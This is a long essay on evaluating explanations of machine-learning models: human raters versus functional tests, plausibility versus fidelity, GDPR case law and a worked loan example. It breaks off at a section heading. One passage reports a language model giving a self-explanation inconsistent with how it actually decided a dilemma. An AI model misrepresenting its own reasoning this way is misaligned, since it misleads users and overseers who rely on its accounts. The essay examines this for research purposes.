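# Are Humans the Right Judges of Explanation Quality?

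## What it means to judge an explanation

An explanation answers why something happened, or why a person or machine decided as it did. Juries compare explanations of a death, and newspaper readers compare those of a bank's collapse. People now also have to compare explanations of what machine-learning models do, such as why a program refused a loan or labelled a scan as cancer. Such a model may contain billions of numbers set by training, and reading them all would not reveal why one applicant was refused. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to explain such models. It has many ways of explaining a model but no agreed way of grading the result. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, counted 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

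One simple way to judge explanations is to ask people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants see pairs of explanations and pick the better one. Whether their pick should count depends on what "better" means, and it can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "good"

One way to judge an explanation is by how accurately it identifies what caused the thing it explains, whether that is an event or a model's output. For model outputs, papers call this fidelity, faithfulness or correctness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a program that recognises a bird in a photograph. An explanation that points to a feature the program didn't use to identify the bird lacks fidelity, even if the feature is a beak. Fidelity is easier to define than to measure, because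 nobody knows a large model's true reasons. Researchers use proxy measures instead, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that these can rank the same explanations differently.

An explanation can also be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against mistaking plausibility for fidelity. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a plausible explanation seems logical and coherent whether or not it is correct. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, imagine a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a lay reader, while a doctor spots the bad reasoning in it. But experts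 can misjudge explanations too. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model relies on a statistical pattern that nobody has discovered yet.

An explanation can also be judged by its usefulness, meaning whether it lets its reader do something. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask that insights into a model lead to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. What counts as useful depends on the reader's job. A developer wants to repair the model, and a clinician needs grounds for a diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation can still be too technical for the person who needs it. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they treat fidelity as necessary for usefulness but not sufficient.

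The remaining meaning is social desirability, which is whether spreading an explanation has good effects on the people it reaches, including those who never judged it. Lists of criteria in machine learning tend to leave this out. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses faithfulness, plausibility and utility. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) lists effective communication, sufficient accuracy, sufficient truth and the user's own sense of understanding, all of which concern the system and its user. The social sciences come closer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of that literature, notes that people also explain to persuade and to assign blame, and that the explainer's goals may differ from the listener's. An explanation that assigns blame affects the person blamed, even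 if that person neither gave nor received it.

### What people judge, and how

Feature attribution, one of two kinds of explanation that recur in the research, scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, often as a heatmap over an image or a text. It is simplest for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum. Each feature contributes its weight times its value, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. Neural networks are not weighted sums, so attribution methods approximate each feature's contribution. LIME, for example, fits a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others. Both methods need a convention for representing an absent feature, such as a grey patch, a zero or an average value, and different conventions can give different scores.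 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes a checklist on which researchers state the assumptions behind their attributions.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. It can be easy to read and still be wrong about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, an active measure that again killed the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

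Researchers test explanations with or without people. A functional test needs no human opinion because it is computed on the model. For example, the tester might erase the words that an attribution scores highest and measure how much the output changes. Some tests use a planted ground truth, which is a known cause of the model's behaviour that the experimenters built in. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote captions into the corners of training photographs and controlled how often the captions were right. A model trained on accurate captions will rely on them, so its attribution should highlight the caption.

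In a human-subject experiment, people rate explanations or do a task with them. Two tasks are common. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output will change when the input changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the second task asked people what would have to change to produce a desired output, but prediction has become the usual form since *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will infer that the model would also answer "yes" for starfish. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

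Some experimenters run the task both with and without the explanation to measure what the explanation adds, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does. An LLM judge, a large language model that rates explanations or predicts from them, often replaces the person. Researchers don't agree on which meaning of "good" these tasks measure. Mayne and colleagues treat better prediction as a sign of fidelity, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to measure usefulness.

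### A refused loan

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences visible. Suppose a bank's program computes

score = 3P + L − 0.2I

and refuses the loan when the score exceeds 2. P is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the applicant has ever made a late payment. I is an income band from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest). An applicant from the postcode, with no late payments and an income in band 1, asks why the bank refused.

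| Applicant | P | L | I | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual applicant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 | Refuse |
| Same person, highest income | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | Refuse |
| Same person, different postcode | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | Approve |
| Different postcode, late payment, lowest income | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Approve |

People inside the postcode always score at least 2.4 and those outside it never score above 1, so the other two terms never change a decision.

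The explanation "refused for the postcode" is much more faithful than "refused for low income", because changing the postcode reverses the refusal, while raising the applicant's income to the top band does not. Income does enter the formula, though, and moving from band 3 down to band 1 adds 0.4 to the score. Low income therefore correctly explains why the score is 2.8 instead of 2.4. It fails here because the applicant asked why the bank refused instead of approving. Explanations generally answer a contrast like this, and an explanation that is true for one contrast can be false for another.

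A feature attribution for the same decision needs careful interpretation, even though the model is small. Multiplying each feature's weight by its value gives 3 for the postcode, 0 for late payments and −0.2 for income. The zero means only that this applicant had no late payments, not that the model ignores them. The −0.2 suggests that income helped the applicant, because the calculation compares band 1 with band 0. A comparison with band 3 gives +0.4, which suggests that income counted against the applicant. Both figures are correct. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) treats such numbers as evidence, which becomes an explanation only once someone interprets it. A careless interpreter could wrongly conclude from a correct calculation that "low income" was a reason for the decision.

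The order probably reverses for plausibility. Most people expect a lender to look at income, so "low income" sounds like an ordinary reason, while "the postcode" sounds arbitrary or discriminatory. A reader may well conclude that the second explanation is faulty, when the fault is actually in the model. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this ambiguity more generally, saying that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot confidently tell whether the explanation is faulty or the model is flawed.

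How useful an explanation is depends on whose purposes count. An article on the site Machine Learning for Science (2022) treats bank and borrower as adversaries, and suggests that an explanation in that situation should help its recipient to object or to do better next time. By that standard, "low income" is worse than no explanation, because the applicant might spend two years raising their income to band 3, apply again and be refused again. "The postcode" gives the applicant grounds for a complaint and lets an engineer see which term to remove. A bank that mainly wants fewer complaints would find "low income" more useful.

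For the narrower purpose of predicting the model, usefulness has a number. The formula allows sixteen different applicants, eight of whom it refuses. A reader who believes the postcode explanation predicts all sixteen decisions correctly. One who believes the income explanation, and takes "low" to mean bands 0 and 1, gets eight right, no better than tossing a coin. Mayne and colleagues turn such results into a score by dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

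(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader with no explanation gets half the cases right, the postcode explanation scores 1 and the income explanation scores 0. But the result depends on which cases are tested. If the tester had only moved the applicant from band 1 down to band 0, both readers would have correctly predicted a refusal, and the two explanations would have tied.

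Social desirability is the hardest to judge, because nothing in the formula bears on it. If the explanation "the postcode" became public, a regulator might force the bank to drop the term. Residents might also conclude that no lender will accept them, and stop applying. "Low income" would cause less controversy and leave the practice in place. The outcome depends on what people do with the explanation, and some who could act on an accurate one would rather not have it. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, reports on an experiment with loan decisions in which some participants had a financial stake in the lender's side. In a condition that made fairness auditing salient, these participants were about ten percentage points more likely to skip explanations than participants whose pay was neutral. The gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information,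 so a dislike of reading does not account for it.

### Three candidates for the judge

In the loan case, one can at least hope that the true explanation also has the better effects, but one can't rely on that in suicide reporting. The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after wide publicity about a suicide. Its counterpart, the Papageno effect, is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after coverage of people who came through a crisis. A news story about a suicide often explains it. That explanation may be accurate, and everyone who rates it may find it convincing and informative, while it harms a vulnerable reader who was not asked to rate it. *Suicide Classificaction for News Media Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) notes that the World Health Organization has written guidelines for journalists because of this danger. If the danger is real, an explanation can be faithful, plausible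 and useful, and a responsible editor would still not print it.

There are three competing views on how to judge an explanation. The first is that people should judge it, because explanations exist for people. Supporters of this view have to choose between asking people for ratings and setting them a task, and in the loan case the two methods would probably produce different winners. The second is that explanations should be judged by tests on the model, because fidelity is a fact about the model that readers cannot see. Setting P to 0 turns the refusal into an approval, and on this view that result is enough to judge the explanation. The third is that explanations should be judged by their social consequences, so nobody can judge "refused for the postcode" until they know what happened in the neighbourhood after the news spread.

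## The case for people as judges

A printout of every number in a lender's model would be perfectly accurate but useless to an applicant who was refused a loan. People who want humans to judge explanations start from cases like this. An explanation answers someone's question, so it fails if nobody can use it, however accurate it is.

### An answer to someone's question

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, quote the psychologist Denis Hilton on the verb "explain": "Someone explains something to someone." Unlike a cause, an explanation needs a listener, and whether it works depends partly on that listener. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal. A researcher who has only sent it cannot claim that anyone received and understood it.

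Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, provides the theoretical basis for this view. Miller drew on more than 250 publications and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

The refused applicant asked a contrastive question, which was why the bank refused instead of approving. Miller calls the alternative, here approval, the foil. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg give the example of Mr Jones, who opens a window "because he was hot". That is a poor answer if the questioner wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot explains both actions. It is also poor if the questioner wondered why Ms Smith, who sat nearer the window, didn't open it. The questioner may never have mentioned the foil, so a program that explains itself has to find out or guess it. Knowing the foil makes the explanation easier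 to give, because the program only has to explain the difference between two cases and can leave out every cause they share.

The complete cause of an event may have endless parts, so people select one or two to mention and let the listener fill in the rest. They tend to choose causes close to the event, but will go further back to reach a human action or something abnormal. They also want causes more than statistics. A loan applicant who hears that most similar borrowers default will still want to know why they default.

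Explanations are social in that the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe already. As in other conversations, people expect an explainer to be truthful and relevant, and to say no more than necessary.

These findings support human judges because an event usually has many accurate explanations, so choosing one takes more than checking accuracy. The choice also depends on what the listener asked and already knows. But Miller calls the way people select explanations biased, and his description of how they choose leaves open whether they choose well.

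Miller and his co-authors borrow a criticism of their own field from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers who design for themselves. They think most AI researchers do the same with explanations, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the criticism eight years later. One of its examples is a rejected borrower who receives a list of the 100 most important features, with scores that could all be correct, when a $200 rise in income alone would have secured the loan.

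### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the general idea into a plan for experiments. They argue that people need explanations when nobody can write down completely what a system should achieve. A lender may want a fair model, for instance, without being able to define fairness in code. If a formula could capture everything the lender wanted, engineers could optimise the model for it directly. This gives some reason to doubt that a formula could capture everything people want from an explanation, although Doshi-Velez and Kim do still give formulas a place. They describe three levels of evaluation:

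| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Participants predict a model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts how many features a model uses |

Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence, because it measures how well the system serves its purpose. A homework program that gives hints, for example, succeeds if students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the machine's explanations with ones people write for the same task. These experiments are slow and take up experts' time.

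Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and can include many more participants. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure. The experimenter has to design a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real task, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

Functionally-grounded evaluation corresponds to the functional tests of the previous section. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model being tested. For example, if experiments have shown that people understand shorter lists of rules better, a researcher can rely on that result and count a new method that produces shorter lists as progress. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept functionally-grounded evaluation when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

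This argument is convincing for measures like length, which matter only because of their effect on readers. It is weaker for fidelity, which doesn't depend on readers, so a fidelity test doesn't obviously need support from an experiment with people.

### Raters and test subjects

Studies at the human-grounded level use people in two very different ways. When participants see two explanations and pick the better one, they are raters, and the experimenter wants their opinion. When they predict what the model will do, they are test subjects, and the experimenter compares their predictions with what the model actually did. Test subjects don't judge the explanation, so someone could find it ugly and unconvincing but still provide evidence in its favour by using it to predict the model perfectly.

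In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, Stumpf, Teso and Daly similarly distinguish self-reported from observed understanding. Researchers can measure self-reported understanding with a questionnaire, asking people how far they agree with "I can predict how the model will behave", but to measure observed understanding they have to ask people to make the predictions. The seminar's participants recommend measuring both, because people who overestimate their understanding may rely on a system too much, and people who underestimate it may use the system too little. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent these misjudgements. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts greatly overestimated their understanding of explanation methods they had helped to create.

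Many who want people involved in evaluating explanations argue only for using them as test subjects. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, put humans "at the center of explainability research". But they say experiments should measure whether explanations improve people's performance on a task, not whether people find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. They consider this especially important for generative models, whose explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

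Miller, Howe and Sonenberg are more favourable to raters. They also want experiments on behaviour, but they suggest that programs should favour the simple, general and coherent explanations that people prefer, which may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust. Such a program will tend to please raters. Whether it also informs them depends on how reliably people prefer true explanations, which other experiments have examined.

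People's ratings are the right measure when an explanation is meant to produce an opinion. Martens and colleagues list customer satisfaction among the reasons companies explain decisions, and a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied should ask them, though their answers would not show whether the explanation was true.

Using test subjects doesn't remove human judgement either, because someone has to choose the task. Predicting the decisions on sixteen imaginary applicants may suit an auditor, but a refused applicant who wants to contest one decision doesn't need to predict any others. An explanation that does well on the auditor's task could therefore be little help to the applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this and reject a universal benchmark. They ask researchers to state the task, the people it serves and what would count as success.

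### How often researchers test on people

In 2017 Miller, Howe and Sonenberg scanned the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. They judged 17 of the papers to be on topic, and 14 of those presented something that could be evaluated. Four of the 14 used data from studies of human behaviour. Miller and colleagues described the scan only as illustrative, but later and larger reviews, including two cited by Suh and colleagues, also found little testing with people. Wells and Bednarz (2021) found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

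Suh and colleagues' own count gives a far lower figure. They found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method on people. They collected the papers from the database Scopus with a librarian's help, then read the 253 whose titles or abstracts had terms that suggested human testing.

The figure is best read as a minimum. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list didn't include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

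Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test fidelity and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For mainstream machine learning, a figure of between 10% and 20% for papers with user studies therefore seems more realistic than 0.7%.

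The existing tests are often weak. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students even when the intended users were doctors or pilots. In many, participants answered little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others compared the new method with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. So even among the few studies with people, many used them only as raters, and under conditions that favoured the researchers' own method.

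People who use these methods at work don't test them on others much either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Only four had run a user study for the project they described, and 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 26 found the explanations at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues are cautious about this result, partly because satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and partly because earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

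These counts support Miller's charge of neglect. They don't show that people are good judges, or that the missing experiments would have changed which methods won.

### What researchers now ask for

Suh and colleagues want journal and conference reviewers to push back when a paper claims explainability without evidence from people. They compare this practice to selling a drug without clinical trials because its biology looks promising. The comparison supports using people as test subjects more than as raters, since a drug trial mainly measures whether patients recover, not whether they like the drug. Suh and colleagues answer the objection that human participants are biased and hard to recruit by arguing that the datasets used to measure accuracy also contain human biases, yet researchers still use them. They make an exception for explanations that reveal a scientific principle, because experts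 can check the principle directly.

Others want tests on the model to come first. The Dagstuhl participants would check an explanation's fidelity and stability before showing it to anyone, so that experimenters don't waste their subjects' time on technically unsound explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues also regard fidelity as usually necessary, but they mention an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

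They also propose a way to run fewer experiments. Researchers would choose a real task, measure how well people perform it with different explanations, and find out which automated scores predict that performance. They could then use those scores in place of further experiments, but only for that task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for such links between levels of evaluation in 2017. According to the practitioners surveyed, the links are still missing. Only about a third of them used quantitative measures at all, which Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute to the measures' lack of proven relevance to practitioners' work.

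### The legal version

European law gives the person affected by an automated decision a right to understand it. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how the rating had been reached, but the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

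In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what a person is entitled to know about an automated decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court compared translations of this phrase and treated their meanings as complementary. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the German and English that it should be intelligible or valuable.

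It then reasoned from the purpose of the right. The regulation lets people contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

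An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the customer to receive the formula and the values it assigned to her. The Court of Justice suggested that a simpler explanation could be enough, one that told her how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank would do this by telling the applicant that it would have approved the same person from another postcode.

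If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Germany's highest civil court considered a similar dispute over the credit bureau SCHUFA in October 2026. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) compared the German cases with three European rulings from 2023 and 2025 that had strengthened people's rights to information. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected SCHUFA's general appeal to trade secrecy and held that the bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data. A court in Dresden must now rehear four cases.

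The legal standard differs from both scientific ones. It requires an explanation that the affected person can understand, but that person doesn't have to rate it or take a comprehension test. A judge or regulator decides whether it is clear enough. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to match the real calculation, which the affected person can seldom check. The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because a very good credit standing didn't fit with a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false account that fit the refusal, she would have needed access to the real calculation to find out.

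## The case for testing explanations against the model

Researchers who want to test explanations against the model think that most readers, like the Austrian customer, have no access to the real calculation.

### Why approval measures plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg begin with a case in which an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Engineers add a component that writes a sentence explaining each of a model's decisions, and train it on explanations written by people. The component will learn to write what a person would have written, but nothing in its training requires the sentence to match what the model computed.

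Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and should play no part in a test of fidelity. Checking whether an explanation of a model's reasoning is accurate requires comparing it with that reasoning, but readers want an explanation because they don't know the reasoning. They can only judge how well the explanation fits what they already expect.

They reject human-made answer keys for the same reason. Researchers often ask people to mark the words or image regions that justify the right answer, then score an explanation by how much it overlaps with those marks. The marks show how a person would have decided. They are especially unhelpful when the model is wrong, because an accurate explanation of a mistake should point to whatever caused it.

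Jacovi and Goldberg also deny that better decisions by users are evidence of fidelity. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the nicer-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The program would be useful, but it could badly mislead other readers. For instance, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take the explanation as a true account of the model's grounds.

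People can know a little about a model, so it is too strong to claim that readers have nothing to compare an explanation with. If a bank gives "low income" as its reason for refusing a loan, the borrower could cast doubt on that explanation without seeing the bank's formula, by finding a rich neighbour whom the bank also refused. But that is evidence of how the model behaves, so the borrower would be running an informal functional test. The argument therefore holds for people who see little besides the explanation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies it to the written reasoning of language models, and ties it to the fact that researchers cannot yet see much of what happens inside them. On that version, human judgement could become more reliable as the tools for inspecting models improve.

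### What happens when people pick the winners

If human approval measures how plausible an explanation is, a field that selects its methods by approval will tend to produce more plausible explanations. Herman (2017) warned of this in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* and distinguished two kinds of explanation. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, like the most accurate decision tree of a given size. A persuasive explanation gives up some fidelity to suit its readers. This can be harmless, as when someone cuts a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that people can read it.

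Herman expected the drift to happen without anyone intending it. Methods that score well with people get published, and other researchers build on them, copying whatever people happened to like even if nobody knows which feature produced the high scores. If users have a mistaken idea of the model, explanations that share the mistake can end up scoring well. As a first remedy, Herman proposed that researchers build the most faithful explanation they can, test it without people, and only then adapt it to its readers. Researchers could then still offer the selective explanations that Miller found people prefer, while keeping track of how much faithfulness is lost.

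Herman had no data, but a later experiment shows how the drift could work. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. They also planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that often matched the correct label. Some classifiers were also trained to focus their heatmaps on the clothing, where a person would expect them to be. The share of the heatmap that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points. Training the classifier on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

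In one setting that combined several kinds of extra training, the heatmaps became more plausible while their measured fidelity fell. The classifier did rely on the clothing more than before, but the heatmaps' emphasis on the clothing had apparently grown more than the classifier's reliance on it. A person rating the heatmaps would probably have preferred the less faithful ones. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. An algorithm did the optimising here, so the experiment shows that plausibility can rise while fidelity falls, but not that this has happened among researchers.

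### Plausibility as a criterion

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They cite a review of papers that introduced such methods between 2014 and 2020. Plausibility was the most popular of the twelve criteria in the review, used by 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

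They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there whether or not the observer expected it. Models reach their outputs differently from how people make decisions, so a human explanation is the wrong standard for a model's. They add that choosing the most plausible method is harmful because it leaves the model's mistakes unchanged but makes the explanations for them more convincing. People normally take a good explanation as a sign that the conclusion is right. In two medical imaging tasks, however, Jin and colleagues had found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between the explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

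They also prove that people and AI cannot do better together than the better of the two alone if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a doctor accepts the AI's answer with probability *a*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise gives an independent answer that is as accurate as usual. Then

team accuracy = *a* × AI accuracy + (1 − *a*) × doctor's accuracy

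If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and the doctor accepts 70% of the AI's answers at random, the team is right 87% of the time. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the AI's 90%. To do better than either alone, the team needs explanations that are more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

Jin and colleagues therefore keep a limited role for plausibility, as a signal that should rise and fall with the quality of the prediction. By this standard alone, Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation program would pass, because its highlights look sensible exactly when the model is right. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, so their proposal depends on having a working test of faithfulness.

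### Deleting the inputs that are said to matter

A deletion test scores a heatmap by replacing the image's pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks most important, perhaps in a hundred steps, and recording the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good, because removing the pixels that matter should quickly lower the model's confidence. The insertion score reverses the procedure, starting with a blank image and restoring the top-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

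*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines a similar pair of measures that researchers use for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If an attribution is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

An attribution that passes a removal test identifies inputs the model is sensitive to when they are removed in a particular order and way. It does not show how the model normally reaches its answer. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes heatmaps optimised directly for the insertion score, and separately examines the model's hidden computation to see what produces a high score.

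The main difficulty is that the tester, like the attribution methods, has to choose a value to replace each deleted input. The bank's formula, 3P + L − 0.2I, shows how much this choice can matter. The refused applicant had P = 1 (the postcode), L = 0 (no late payments) and I = 1 (income band 1). Suppose two attributions both rank the postcode first, but one ranks late payments second and the other ranks income second. The tester can replace deleted inputs with zero or with the average of the sixteen possible applicants, which is 0.5 for P, 0.5 for L and 1.5 for I.

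| Replacement | Order of deletion | Score at start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P, L, I | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Zero | P, I, L | 2.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.65 |
| Average applicant | P, L, I | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.90 |
| Average applicant | P, I, L | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.75 |

The attribution with the lower average wins, so the one that ranks late payments second wins when deleted features are replaced with zeros but loses when average values are used, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Deleting the postcode turns the refusal into an approval with either replacement, which confirms that it belongs first.

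In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that, for models that compute a weighted sum, one group of attribution methods gets the best possible deletion score when the tester replaces inputs with zeros, and a different group does when the tester adds random noise. They also compared more than fifteen methods on a large image classifier and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

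The insertion ranking was steadier, but that was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so unlike the training data that the model's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried removed the information while leaving a reasonably normal image. The model even confidently classified many images that contained only filler. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement tailored to each model, which improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

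Other studies try to choose a fair replacement colour. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour of a set of training images instead of black, because one of the explanation methods tested uses black as its own reference point. This removes that method's unfair advantage, though a different neutral colour could still produce a different ranking.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests also assume that each input contributes independently of the others. If a bank refuses anyone with either of two warning flags, and an applicant has both, deleting just one flag doesn't change the decision. A tester who deletes each flag separately would therefore conclude that neither matters.

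### Randomising the model

A faithful explanation has to depend on the model it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this minimum requirement on heatmaps made for trained image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step they made the heatmaps again and measured how similar they were to the originals, for example by correlating the ranks of the pixels.

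In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. A model trained on those labels could memorise them, but it did no better than guessing on new images. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. A method that produces the same explanation before and after the shuffling cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

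The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the model.

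Adebayo and colleagues' finding is some of the best evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", and visual appeal had often guided the development of heatmap methods. The study didn't use human raters, but anyone judging by eye could easily have approved a heatmap that had almost nothing to do with what the model had learned.

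Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A method that displayed a scrambled copy of the model's weights would pass, because its output would change with the weights, but it would explain nothing. The result can also depend on how the experimenter measures similarity. For integrated gradients, a popular method, the bird's shape remained visible after the experimenters had randomised several layers. The pixel ranks also stayed similar if the experimenters ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised.

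### Inserting a hint

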